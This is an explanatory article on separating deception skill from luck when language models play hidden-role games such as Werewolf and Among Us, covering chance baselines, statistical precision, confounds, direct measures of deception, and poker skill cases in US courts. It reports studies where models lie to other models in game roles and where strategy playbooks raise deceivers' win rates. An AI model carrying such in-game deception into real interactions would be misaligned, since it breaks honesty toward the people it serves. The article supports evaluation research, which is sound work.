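# Separating deception skill from luck in multiplayer game evaluations

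## How hidden-role games are used to compare models

In a hidden-role game, an informed minority hides its identity from an uninformed majority. The best-known example is Werewolf, also called Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff invented in Moscow in 1986. The video game Among Us uses the same idea. Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models play these games against one another and have ranked the models by their wins.

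Players on the hidden side have to mislead the others to win, so a ranking based on these games partly reflects skill at deception. But the result of each game also depends on who got which role, who the partners and opponents were, who spoke first, and the randomness in how a language model picks its words. Luck here means everything that would change if the same models replayed the game.

### The rules of Werewolf

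A moderator (a program, when language models play) secretly assigns each player a role. A few players are werewolves, the deceivers, and they learn who the other werewolves are. The rest belong to the village. They are the detectors, and each knows only their own role.

Play then alternates between night and day. At night the werewolves secretly agree on one villager to kill. In the morning the moderator announces the death, and the survivors, including the werewolves, discuss who might be guilty and then vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and in many versions the moderator reveals that player's side. The village wins when no werewolves are left. In most of the model experiments described here, the werewolves win once they equal the remaining villagers in number, because the village can no longer outvote them.

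Most versions add special roles on the village side. A seer (sometimes called a "prophet" or "detective") learns one player's allegiance each night. A doctor or guard protects one player from the night kill. A witch can save one victim and poison one player, once each. The roles and rules differ between studies. The seven-player game in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) has two werewolves, a seer, a guard, three villagers and an elected sheriff, who sets the speaking order and casts 1.5 votes. The eight-player game in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) has a witch and a seer but no guard. Such differences can change win rates by more than the gap between two good models.

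Researchers used Mafia to study deception before language models could play it. Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022) recruited 460 people for online games in *Putting the Con in Context*. They saw the game as useful because villagers gain when the group's beliefs are true, mafiosi gain when they are false, and the experimenter knows everyone's role throughout. Mafia also suits language model evaluation because each game has a recorded winner, so nobody has to judge how convincing a lie was. The opponents improve as models improve, so the test doesn't become too easy the way a fixed list of questions does.

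*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) describes an early tournament run at Google. Eight players (two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers) bid for the right to speak, from 0 for "observe and listen" to 4 for having to answer someone. Three Gemini and three GPT models first played within their own families, and then the two winners, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, played each other. Gemini came out ahead, mostly through its play as a villager. GPT-4's wordy, indirect style as a werewolf tended to make the Gemini villagers suspicious. Each pair played 10 games, five with each assignment of sides, and Bailis and colleagues warned that this might be too few for robust results. As *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out, the ratings also compare models only with each other, so they don't measure how a model would fare against people.

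Evaluations have since become much larger. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) report 31,472 Werewolf games among eight models from early 2026. They still don't rank the models by raw win rate, arguing that it mixes a model's skill with the luck of the role it drew.

### What chance alone produces

Part of a werewolf's win rate comes from the rules of the game. For example, a small game might have five players, one werewolf, no special roles, and a vote before the first night. If nobody learns anything from the discussion, each vote removes a player at random. The werewolf survives the first vote with probability 4/5, and the night kill then leaves three players. The werewolf survives the second vote with probability 2/3 and kills the one remaining villager. The werewolf therefore wins with probability 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, or about 53%.

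The chance baseline is the deceivers' win rate when nobody talks and everyone votes at random. In this setup, a lone werewolf wins slightly more than half its games by chance. A model that wins half its games as the werewolf is therefore doing slightly worse than chance, even though it looks evenly matched with the village.

Random voting is a theoretically justified baseline. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved in *Mafia* that the village can do no better in a game without a seer. In their scheme, the villagers all announce a number simultaneously, and the remainder when the sum is divided by the number of players determines the victim. The werewolves cannot influence the choice as long as the villagers are a majority and vote accordingly. A cleverer scheme would not help the village, because the werewolves could follow it too, posing as villagers until they had the numbers to win.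 Wang (2024), in *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game*, found one small exception, which is that when both sides have equal numbers at a vote, the werewolves can stop pretending and force a tie. With two werewolves against two villagers, and werewolves who must outlast the whole village, this raises their chance of winning from 3/4 to 7/8. The baseline is therefore also roughly what ideal players would achieve if speech and behaviour revealed nothing. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, suggested using it this way, with departures from the formula as evidence about the players' psychology.

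Migdał's formula covers any number of players. Write w(n, m) for the chance that m deceivers among n players win, starting with a vote. The vote removes a villager with probability (n − m)/n and a deceiver with probability m/n, and either way a villager dies in the night, so

w(n, m) = (n − m)/n × w(n − 2, m) + m/n × w(n − 2, m − 1).

The chance is 0 when no deceivers are left and 1 when they outnumber the villagers. What happens at equal numbers depends on the rules. Under Migdał's main rule the game goes on until one side is gone, and a tied vote removes one of the tied players at random. Under the rule more common in model experiments, the deceivers have already won. Working the formula through for a few small games gives these baselines:

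| Players at first vote | Deceivers | Baseline if deceivers must outlast the village | Baseline if deceivers win at equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 6 | 2 | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| 7 | 2 | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 8 | 2 | 54.7% | 84.4% |
| 9 | 1 | 40.6% | 40.6% |

Adding villagers can, counterintuitively, help the deceiver. Under the first rule, a lone deceiver among four players wins 37.5% of the time, and adding five more villagers raises that to 40.6%. This happens because the total goes from even to odd. Adding one villager to an even total gives the village no extra round of voting, but it makes each vote less likely to hit the deceiver. With an even number of players, the rule for who wins when the two sides are equal in number can double the baseline.

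Braverman and colleagues concluded that in large games the two sides have comparable chances when the number of deceivers is on the order of the square root of the number of players. In their simulations, the break-even point was about 0.64 times the square root, or about 64 deceivers in a game of 10,000 players. Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, found that their theorem did not strictly establish the square-root result and supplied a proof that does.

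Once a single seer is added, the werewolves must be a fixed fraction of the town for the game to be fair, however large the town is. According to Braverman and colleagues, the seer's list of innocent players matters more than any werewolves the seer catches. Villagers who know they can trust each other can coordinate their votes, much as the werewolves coordinate their kills.

Adding a seer raises the village's chance of winning in a small game. Suppose a game has six players, one of them a werewolf, and starts with a night, so that five players reach the first vote. Without a seer, the village wins 7/15 of the time, or 47% (the complement of the 8/15 above). Wang simulated the same game with one villager turned into a seer who reveals everything at the best moment, and the village won 70% of the time. Nobody else in the simulation could claim to be the seer. Werewolves in real games can,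 and false role claims are among the first lies they try, so the benefit in actual play is probably smaller.

Even "voting at random" needs a definition. In the eight-player set-up of Werewolf Arena, play begins with a night, so usually seven players reach the first vote. Without the special roles, the formula gives the werewolves 77% and the village 23%. Bailis and colleagues simulated silent play and found that the village won only 1.2% of 100,000 games, although their version included a doctor. The difference lies mainly in the vote. Their players each pick a name independently, and an exile needs more than half of all votes, so most days nobody leaves while the night kills continue. (They also report that the village wins every game once a seer announces each werewolf found and everyone believes it. That is hard to square with their printed procedure, in which the werewolves can kill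 the seer on the first night.)

Win rates in actual play by capable models can differ widely from any of these figures. To balance their rules, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in all eight seats and played 500 games under each of four rule sets. Under standard rules the village won 73.4% of games, because the seer revealed its role at once, the doctor protected it every night, and the werewolves had no good counter. The village's win rate fell to 56.7% after the team barred the doctor from protecting itself or the same player twice in a row, let tied votes pass without an elimination, and rotated the order of speaking and voting. The same model played every seat throughout, so the 17-point drop comes from the rules. In the *CaM-Wolf* (2026) experiments, by contrast, the werewolves won notably more often, whichever language model was playing.

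A model's overall win rate therefore depends heavily on how often it played on the favoured side. If werewolves win 77% of games and two identical models play 100 games each, one as a werewolf 30 times and the other 20 times, their expected win rates are 39% and 34%. Dealing two werewolf cards at random among eight players easily produces that difference in roles. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies* removes this distortion by reporting a separate win rate for each side, but this doesn't establish how precise each rate is.

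### How precise is a win rate?

A win rate is estimated from a limited number of games, so it may differ from the true probability of winning, p. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the variance of a single result, meaning its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p). For the lone werewolf above, this is 8/15 × 7/15, or 0.249, close to the maximum of 0.25 at p = ½. For a player who wins 90% of the time, it is only 0.09. Results are therefore noisiest in close contests, which are also the most important ones to settle when ranking players.

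Averaging over n independent games divides the variance by n. The square root of the result, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimated win rate and the true one. For the lone werewolf, it is 5 percentage points after 100 games. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it to 2.5 points takes 400 games.

A 95% confidence interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. *WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf benchmark of 100 games, reports its averages with these intervals. In the Game Arena rule tests, the village won 56.7% of 500 games. The standard error is 2.2 points, so the interval is about 52.4% to 61.0%.

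The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The village's win rate fell by 16.7 points between the standard and the final Game Arena rules, with a standard error of 3.0 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. When the only change was forbidding the doctor to protect itself, the rate fell from 73.4% to 72.4%. The standard error of that difference is 2.8 points, so it is unclear whether the rule had any effect.

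The method breaks down with very few games. In a Werewolf Arena pairing, each model played five games as a werewolf. If a model won four of them, the formula would give an interval from 45% to 115%. If it won all five, the standard error would be zero and the interval would shrink to exactly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for small samples, including the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that stays between 0 and 100%. It gives 38% to 96% for four wins out of five, and 57% to 100% for five out of five. A model that won four games could therefore have a true win rate below half or close to 100%, and one that won all five could still have only a modest advantage.

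Such calculations are routine in most experimental sciences, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found them noticeably absent from the question-and-answer tests that developers use to compare language models. The omission matters because a model does not give the same answers every time. According to *evalci* (2026), one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

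Log-odds are useful for comparing win rates when baselines differ. The odds of winning are p/(1 − p), and their natural logarithm is the log-odds, or logit. A 50% chance has a logit of 0, a 75% chance (odds of 3 to 1) has 1.10, and a 25% chance has −1.10. Logits have no upper limit, unlike percentages, which makes them a more natural scale for adding up advantages. If a werewolf wins 60% of five-player games, where the baseline is 53.3%, its logit is 0.27 above chance. The same 0.27 in a game with a 77.1% baseline means winning 81.6%. The advantage is 6.7 percentage points in the first game and 4.4 in the second, but equal in log-odds. A skilled liar may not actually gain a constant amount of log-odds from game to game, but this is a convenient assumption that Elo and most other rating systems depend on.

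If model A wins 60 of 100 five-player games as the lone werewolf and model B wins 50 of 100, the ten-point gap has a standard error of seven points, so luck could easily have produced it. More games would show whether A wins more often, but not whether it is better at deception. A may have faced weaker villagers, or it may be better at choosing whom to kill at night, which takes no lying.

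## What deception skill is and how it differs from winning

Researchers usually run these games to learn about deception, not about winning. *Among Us* (2025) rates models with a "deception Elo", a chess-style score, and treats it as a measure of the capability to deceive. Deception skill here means a model's tendency to create false beliefs that serve its goal, under stated rules and against stated opponents. It differs from winning because a model can win without creating any false beliefs, or lose despite creating many.

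### The exact claim

"A deceives better than B" leaves out most of what a test would need. A testable version is: under rules G, with teammates drawn from T and opponents drawn from O, model A's chance of winning as the deceiver exceeds B's by at least δ. In symbols,

p(A | G, T, O) − p(B | G, T, O) ≥ δ.

Here p(A | G, T, O) is the share of games A would win as the deceiver if it played an unlimited number, with seats, speaking order and random sampling varying from game to game. Changing any one term can make a true claim false.

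The rules G determine which abilities help a player win. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, on 22 games, six of them with hidden roles. GPT-5-mini has the highest overall rating across the six hidden-role games. But in Resistance, where secret saboteurs try to get onto mission teams and make the missions fail, it ranks only in the middle of the ten models as a saboteur.

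The letter A also stands for the model together with its prompt, not the model alone. He et al. had GPT-5-mini play werewolves against GPT-5-mini villagers, and gave only the werewolves a strategy "playbook" that the model had written after reading records of its own games. The werewolves' win rate rose from 37% to 67%, with 60 games in each condition. With a playbook that the model wrote from the rules alone, they won 18%, less than with no playbook. Two studies that prompt the same model differently may therefore, in effect, be testing different deceivers.

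A werewolf's chance of winning depends partly on its teammates, since there is usually more than one werewolf. In He and colleagues' tournament, one model fills every seat on a team, so each Werewolf result reflects two copies of a model working together. Qwen3-1.7B's werewolves cast 36% of their day votes against their own partner, while GPT-5-mini's cast none. Voting against a partner can be a bluff, but a rate that high is probably confusion. Either way, these votes affect the win rate, and a model that coordinates badly could still be a good liar when it plays alone.

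The opponents O need to be described in as much detail as the deceiver. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us inside Minecraft, with two impostors and six crewmates, and varied the software that handles each model's memory and planning. When GPT-4.1-mini played every role, the impostors won 60% of 48 games against crewmates with one memory and planning set-up, and 25% of 48 games against crewmates with another. The standard error of that difference is about 9 percentage points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The crewmates were the same model in both cases, so naming the opposing model isn't enough to define O.

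The mix of opponents can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A wins 90% of its games against weak villagers and 30% against strong ones, while B wins 70% and 45%. If half the opponents are weak, A is ahead, 60% to 57.5%. If only a quarter are weak, B is ahead, 51% to 45%. Both rankings are correct for their mix of opponents, but an evaluation that reports only "win rate as werewolf" doesn't state which mix it used. Tournaments can skew the mix by accident. In He and colleagues' tournament, no model plays against itself, so the strongest model never faces the strongest villagers. Their rating formula adjusts for opponents' strength, but a raw win rate would not. Ahn and colleagues' main tournament avoids the problem because each of its 12 models plays impostor against all 12, including itself.

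The margin δ excludes differences that are real but too small to matter, such as a gap of half a percentage point in win rate, which a researcher could detect with enough games. Choosing δ in advance also makes clear how much evidence is necessary. In the 12-model tournament, each model played 96 games as impostor. Gemini-3-flash won 70.8% of its games and Kimi-K2.5 won 66.7%, a gap of about 4 points with a standard error of nearly 7. The bottom two models each won 36.5%. These results support the claim that Gemini-3-flash wins more often than the bottom models by a wide margin, say δ = 10 points, but not that it wins more often than Kimi-K2.5 at all.

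### Winning without deceiving

A lie helps a werewolf only if another player believes it and votes accordingly, and that vote changes the game. The win rate measures only how the game ended, not whether these steps occurred. This matters most when the villagers reason poorly, because a werewolf will then often win whatever it says. In He and colleagues' Werewolf games, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, playing as villagers, cast 77% and 76% of their day votes for a werewolf. The four smallest models were not reliably better than chance, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 16%, where random voting would have given 43%. Votes for players who were already dead count as misses, so some of Qwen3-1.7B's shortfall may come from losing track of the game rather than from being deceived.

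He and colleagues also replayed 270 Werewolf games with the same models, seats and roles but no discussion. The werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. Without discussion, the seer couldn't share what it had learned, and the other villagers' votes became about as accurate as random ones. The win rate of GPT-5-mini's villagers fell from 96% to 30%. In this set-up, conversation helps the village more than the werewolves. The Werewolf ratings from the silent games still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the main leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean an identical order). These ratings cover play on both sides, and a werewolf can still mislead other players with its votes. Even so, a ranking that barely changes without discussion is weak evidence of which models lie best.

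Technical failures can also decide games. In He and colleagues' tournament, the program treats a reply in the wrong format as no action, so a villager that garbles its vote in effect abstains. *WOLF* instead replaces malformed replies with conservative defaults. In a small trial by Ahn and colleagues, impostors that could see only what was in front of them killed nobody in ten games. One impostor still won, because the rules give impostors the game when time runs out. These wins count towards p(A | G, T, O), and should if the opponents of interest break down that often, but they are not evidence of deception. A simple precaution is to log every invalid move and report the win rate with and without the affected games.

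Impostors in Among Us can also win by killing when nobody is watching and then leaving. Ahn and colleagues defined 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour, had a language model label them in 192 games, and correlated how often each occurred in a game with whether the impostors won. Taking care to avoid witnesses when killing had the strongest correlation, at +0.43, followed by fleeing after a kill, at +0.41. Inventing an alibi had a correlation of −0.02. The high correlations are partly arithmetic, because impostors win mostly by killing until the crewmates no longer outnumber them, so the games they win contain more kills. Whether an unseen kill is deception is also debatable, since it keeps the others ignorant without giving them a false belief. Ahn and colleagues count it, following older classifications of deception in animals and in war, but they accept that some of what they measured may just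 be competent play.

The crewmates won 105 of the same 192 games, 98 of them by finishing their tasks and only seven by voting out both impostors. The impostors may have talked their way out of nearly every accusation, or the crewmates may have been bad at finding them. The win rate would be the same either way, so it is a poor measure of how well the impostors deceived the crewmates.

Counting false statements would not measure deception reliably, because a true statement can mislead. A werewolf can look innocent by truthfully pointing out that it voted against another werewolf, when it sacrificed that partner for exactly this purpose. A villager who sincerely accuses the wrong person also says something false without meaning to deceive anyone. A measure of deception has to account for both cases, and researchers have tried several measures.

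### Measuring deception directly

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed what players said in 1,100 text-only games of Among Us, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crew size and number of impostors. Llama 3.2 played every seat. Gemini sorted the deceptive statements into three types: falsification (saying something false), concealment (leaving out relevant facts) and equivocation (using vague language that misleads but is technically true). Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. Gemini could not classify the remaining 6%.

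A test that counted only falsehoods would therefore have missed nearly everything the study calls deception. But it isn't clear how much of the equivocation was deception. Equivocation was the dominant label for crewmates as well as impostors, and crewmates have no reason to mislead anyone. Llama 3.2 may simply speak vaguely. The labels are also somewhat unreliable. On a sample of 50 statements, two human coders agreed 73% of the time. Gemini agreed with the humans 86% of the time, but when one label is so common, two coders can agree often without being good at telling the types apart.

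None of the types predicted who won. The estimated odds of winning did not change with each additional equivocal statement. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. Longer games would produce the same pattern, since they have more meetings and so more of every kind of statement. At least for this model, deceptive talk and winning appear largely unrelated. Results from a single older model can't show whether this also holds when comparing different models.

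*WOLF* collects judgments of deception from the players in its 100 Werewolf games. After every statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive, and everyone else records how suspicious they found it. The suspicion scores come close to fitting the definition of deception skill because they track what the other players believe. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended with no declared winner.

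The best-known result from *WOLF*, based on over 7,200 statements, is that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. A breakdown by role in the same paper covers only 324 statements. In it, werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements (76%) as deceptive, which is hard to reconcile with the 31%. Villagers labelled 107 of their 150 (71%) as deceptive, which is a more serious problem because villagers have little reason to lie. *WOLF* attributes the villagers' figure to their habit of admitting to hedging and cautious omissions. If so, the labels measure how readily a model will call its own speech deceptive, and they barely distinguish liars from honest players.

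This affects the detection results too, since *WOLF* scores the listeners against the speakers' own labels. When listeners flagged a statement as deceptive, the speaker had labelled it deceptive 71–73% of the time. But speakers labelled 69.4% of all statements deceptive, so flagging statements at random would have been right about 69% of the time. The suspicion scores are a little more informative. Average suspicion of werewolves was 53%, against 48% for villagers, and it rose during the game. But suspicion of the doctor, who is on the village's side, was higher than for werewolves, at 61%.

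Another approach is to have an outsider read the conversation. *Hidden in Plain Text* used GPT-4-Turbo to identify the two mafiosi from transcripts of Mafia games. GPT-4o had played 35 of the games, and people had played the other 28, which came from Ibraheem and colleagues' dataset. The study treated mafiosi who were harder to identify as better deceivers. This removes two of the problems with win rates, because the same detector judges everyone and it doesn't matter how well the villagers voted.

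The detector named at least one mafioso correctly in 52.3% of the transcripts from GPT-4o's games and 58.6% of those from human games. It named both in 8.1% and 12.6%, respectively. *Hidden in Plain Text* concludes that language models deceive more effectively than people, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 111 and 87 transcripts behind these percentages are overlapping pieces of the same 63 games, cut off after the first day, the second day and so on. Even if they were all independent, the 6.3-point gap would have a standard error of about 7 points. Random guessing also does slightly better on the human games (40.3% against 37.8%), because they had fewer players. In the few games that reached a fourth day, the detector did better on GPT-4o than on people.

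The transcripts also differed greatly in length. An average game between people contained about 430 words, while one between copies of GPT-4o contained nearly 30,000. A detector might miss clues in so much text, or it might benefit from having more of them, so it's difficult to know which side this favours. The study also treats everything a mafioso says as a lie, which is a problem because the detector needs mafiosi to sound different from villagers. If GPT-4o's villagers sound evasive, its mafiosi will be hard to pick out even if they lie badly.

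Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, study that difference between roles in detail and are more cautious about calling it deception. They analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf, played by 12 models. Because seers and other special roles talk about different things from everyone else, they compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, adjusting for the model and the length of each statement. The werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty. An apparent increase in emotional language depended on one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Without that word, the difference fell from 0.139 hits per 100 words to 0.002.

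Three people also rated 392 of the statements from 0 to 3 on a set of written criteria, or rubric. They didn't know who had written each statement or in what role. Werewolves scored higher on four of the six criteria, with the largest gap (0.42 points) for excessive defensive explanation. The raters agreed closely with one another. Cui and colleagues nevertheless give several reasons not to read these scores as measures of lying:

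- Nobody checked whether any of the statements were true. A werewolf may state a fact, and a villager may be mistaken.
- The raters all used the same rubric, so their agreement shows that they applied it consistently, not that it captures deception.
- The team had chosen most of the criteria because they separated the roles in an earlier round of scoring by language models.
- The wording matters. When a model rescored 200 statements with a differently worded rubric, as many as 53 of the scores on a single criterion changed.

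In the study, a simple text classifier could tell the werewolf side from ordinary villagers with 88% accuracy, but the same kind of classifier could tell honest special roles, such as the seer, from ordinary villagers with 90% accuracy. The classifiers were evidently picking up on what different roles talk about rather than on deception. The comparison with honest roles is the study's most useful check, and any proposed measure of deception in these games should have to pass a similar test by showing that it doesn't also flag players who are telling the truth.

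A better measure would probably combine parts of these designs. The game program has every player's role on record, so it can check many statements for truth. It can also ask each listener privately, before and after a statement, who they think the werewolves are. The deceiver's effect is then how far it moved the listeners' guesses away from the truth, whether or not it used falsehoods. None of these four studies does all of this, and none uses its measure to rank a large set of models.

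### Deception and general ability

A model that reasons better will probably lie better, but it will also remember more of the conversation, follow the rules more reliably and choose better targets at night. A deception rating could therefore mostly measure general ability. He and colleagues tagged each of their games with the skills it requires and calculated separate ratings for each tag. Ratings from the ten games tagged "deception" put 43 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the overall ratings, which cover 18 competitive games.

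Some of this agreement is built in, because the ten deception games are among the 18 and account for about 59% of the games the models played. The tag also applies to a whole game rather than to one side of it, so a model can earn a high "deception" rating by catching liars well, or even by being honest. Qwen3-1.7B ranked last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants try to bluff smuggled goods past a sheriff who may inspect their bags. As a merchant, it put smuggled goods in only 2% of its bags, and as sheriff it inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe.

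Comparisons with outside tests avoid the overlap. Across the ten models, ratings in the hidden-role games have a rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 0.90 with scores on ToMBench, a test of reasoning about what characters in a story know and believe. These correlations are high, but the models differ so much in size that almost any demanding test would rank GPT-5-mini above a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Comparing models of similar general ability, which are the ones people most want to rank, would show more clearly whether hidden-role games measure something the other tests do not.

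In Ahn and colleagues' comparison of 12 models, those that won more as impostors also tended to win more as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. The square of this is about 0.5, so crewmate win rates account statistically for roughly half of the variation in impostor win rates. There could also be a separate ability to play the impostor, but its size is uncertain. With only 12 models, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. Each win rate also has a standard error of around 5 points, and this kind of noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

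Ratings within individual games are better evidence that the two roles require different skills. In Resistance, GPT-5-mini has the highest rating of the ten models on the honest side, 1296, but only 1076 as a saboteur. Qwen2.5-3B has a similar saboteur rating, 1050, but the lowest rating on the honest side, 603. A single overall rating for Resistance would put these two models far apart, even though their saboteur ratings are close. Evaluations therefore need, at a minimum, to report each side separately. This keeps skill at detection out of the saboteur score, but it does not isolate deception, because a saboteur also needs to reason and plan.

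### Would perfect play leave anything to measure?

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that these games can compare good deceivers. In a game with no seer, if the villagers learn to spot werewolves, perhaps by noting who argued for votes that killed innocent players, the werewolves can respond by behaving exactly as villagers would. If the werewolves get ahead by talking the village into bad decisions, the villagers can ignore the discussion and vote at random. Once both sides play well enough, neither gains anything from talking, and the win rate settles near the chance baseline. Two excellent deceivers would then have the same win rate, so playing more games would not help distinguish them.

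For games without a seer, this is close to what Braverman and colleagues proved. Special roles complicate the argument because a seer brings in real information that random voting would waste. A defender of the argument can reply that skilled players would then compete mainly over when the seer should speak up and whom the doctor should protect, which is more like a guessing game than a contest of lies. Nobody knows how well this describes perfect play. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (2026) gives the first provably optimal strategies for a game with a detective, but it covers only one mafioso and one detective. Its solution relies partly on cryptography, which language models chatting in a group are unlikely to use. For larger games with special roles, nobody has worked out what ideal players would do or how often each side would win.

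In practice, current models are nowhere near playing perfectly. If both sides were, neither could do better by changing only its own play. But in He and colleagues' experiment, a page or two of written advice raised the win rate of GPT-5-mini's werewolves by 30 points against the same villagers. Villagers who vote for werewolves 16% of the time aren't playing perfectly either, since they could do better by voting at random. Among Ahn and colleagues' 12 models, impostor win rates ranged from 36.5% to 70.8%, so there is still a lot of variation for a ranking to capture.

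The argument still matters for interpreting a ranking because it shows how much depends on O. Against villagers who ignore all discussion and vote at random, all models have the same chance of winning, however well they lie. Differences appear only when the opponents can be misled. Today's win rates therefore partly reflect how well deceivers exploit the mistakes of today's villagers. As villagers improve, the gaps between models could shrink even if the deceivers become better at lying.

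## How courts decided whether poker is a game of skill

Separating skill from luck is much the same problem in poker as in a hidden-role game, because poker players bluff and their results depend on both skill and the cards. Since at least 1892, American judges have argued about whether poker is a game of skill, because the answer can determine whether someone has committed a crime.

*Better Good Than Lucky* (2024), a law review note on poker, explains that a game usually counts as gambling if players pay to take part, can win a prize, and depend on chance to win it. Poker clearly meets the first two conditions, so most disputes are about chance. Nearly every game involves some chance, and states differ on how much makes a game gambling.

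### The legal tests

Most states use the dominant factor test, also called the predominance test, under which a game is gambling if chance influences the outcome more than skill does. In principle, this requires measuring both, and a game that is 51% skill would be legal. But many courts instead ask a causal question, whether skill can override chance. These courts give little weight to statistics on win rates, since no amount of skill changes which cards a player receives.

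A few states, including New York, use the material element test, under which a game is gambling if its outcome depends "in a material degree" on chance, even when skill matters more. A prosecutor only has to show that luck has more than an incidental effect. Scrabble might count as gambling under this test, because players draw their letters at random. Critics complain that judges interpret "material" differently.

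Several states apply an "any chance" test, under which a single random element makes a game count as gambling. Even chess would count if the players drew lots for who moves first. A court can apply the test from the rules of the game alone. The Illinois Supreme Court called the test "essentially no test at all", since every contest involves some chance.

### United States v. DiCristina

The most detailed judicial study of skill in poker came from the case of Lawrence DiCristina, who ran a small poker club in the back room of a Staten Island warehouse from which he also sold electric bicycles. He usually held games two nights a week, and the house took 5% of each pot as its rake. Federal prosecutors charged him under the Illegal Gambling Business Act, a 1970 law aimed at organised crime, although the club had no connection with the Mafia.

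The game was no-limit Texas Hold'em. Each player receives two private cards and can combine them with five shared face-up cards. Players bet in four rounds, and a player wins the pot by having the best hand at the end or by betting until everyone else folds.

In *United States v. DiCristina*, the trial judge, Jack Weinstein (2012), set out the evidence at length, though the jury never heard most of it. Weinstein had ruled that the court should decide whether poker is gambling under the federal law, and he told the jury to assume that it is. After the jury convicted DiCristina, Weinstein heard from experts on both sides.

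Randal Heeb, an economist who also played in national poker tournaments, testified for the defence. He had analysed 415 million hands played on the website PokerStars between April 2010 and March 2011. In one analysis, he picked a starting hand, such as a king and a nine of different suits, and split the players at the median by their results on all their other hands. He then compared how the two halves did with the chosen hand.

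King-nine is easy to play badly, because a pair of kings looks strong but loses to a player who has a king and an ace. At tables with $1 and $2 blinds (the forced bets that start each hand), the better half of players lost an average of $0.42 with it, and the worse half lost $0.97. This is strong evidence of skill, because both halves started with the same cards and good luck on other hands could not have improved a player's results with this one. The government's expert did not address the comparison.

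Heeb also divided the data randomly into two groups, built a skill index from 240 statistics about how people played in the first, and applied it to the second. Players with higher predicted skill won more. When he split the second group at the median predicted skill and simulated contests between the halves at $1/$2 stakes, the more skilled half was ahead 90% of the time after 881 hands, 95% after 1,399 and 99% after 2,871. Players at a live table play about 30 hands an hour, so 881 hands take about 29 hours.

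David DeRosa, an econometrician, testified for the government. He had not analysed poker or seen Heeb's data, so he criticised Heeb's reasoning. Heeb had charted the ten biggest winners and ten biggest losers over a year, and their totals moved steadily apart. DeRosa simulated 1,000 people tossing a coin 100,000 times each, picked out the ten best and ten worst afterwards, and got a very similar chart. Heeb conceded the point, but he showed that poker winners tended to go on winning after he had identified them, while coin tossers did not. Luck still played a visible part, since according to the government one of the ten losers went on to earn more than three of the ten winners. A leaderboard of models can mislead in the same way as DeRosa's chart, because some model will come top even if all of them are equally skilled.

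DeRosa also argued that skill at poker means making money, and that most players lose money. At $5/$10 stakes, only 28% of players finished the year with a profit, or 37% when Heeb added back the rake. Weinstein was not persuaded, because most people who pay to enter chess tournaments also lose money.

DeRosa's most important objection was that players can leave after any hand, so poker should be judged by a single hand, which chance mostly decides. Reaching Heeb's 95% mark would take more than 46 hours of continuous play. Heeb replied that every pitch in baseball takes skill, even though nobody could prove it from one pitch.

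Heeb then put a number on skill's contribution. He assumed that skill decides some share S of contests, which the better player always wins, and that chance decides the rest, which each side wins half the time. The better player's chance of winning is then

P = S + (1 − S)/2, so S = 2P − 1.

The skill measure, S, passes 50% when the better player wins more than 75% of the time. After 240 hands, or eight hours of live play, 76% of the more skilled players were ahead, so S was 52%.

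Weinstein found this persuasive. He read the federal law as covering only games in which chance predominates, took "predominates" to mean that chance determines more than half of the outcome, and held that the government had not shown this for poker. In his view, DiCristina would have won even if the expert evidence had been evenly balanced, because courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. He set aside the verdict in August 2012. He also agreed that poker was gambling under New York's material element test, even though it was not under the federal law.

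Weinstein included deception among the talents of expert players, along with skill with numbers and knowledge of psychology. Heeb's figures measure all of these together, so they don't show how much of a good player's advantage comes from bluffing.

Less than a year after the acquittal, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed it in *United States v. DiCristina* (2013) and ordered the trial court to reinstate the verdict. They held that the law has only three requirements: the business must violate state law, involve at least five people, and either run for more than 30 days or take in $2,000 in a single day. DiCristina's club met all three. The law lists examples of gambling, such as slot machines and lotteries, but the judges read these as illustrations, not as a limit to games of chance. The balance of skill and chance in poker was therefore irrelevant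 to whether the law applied.

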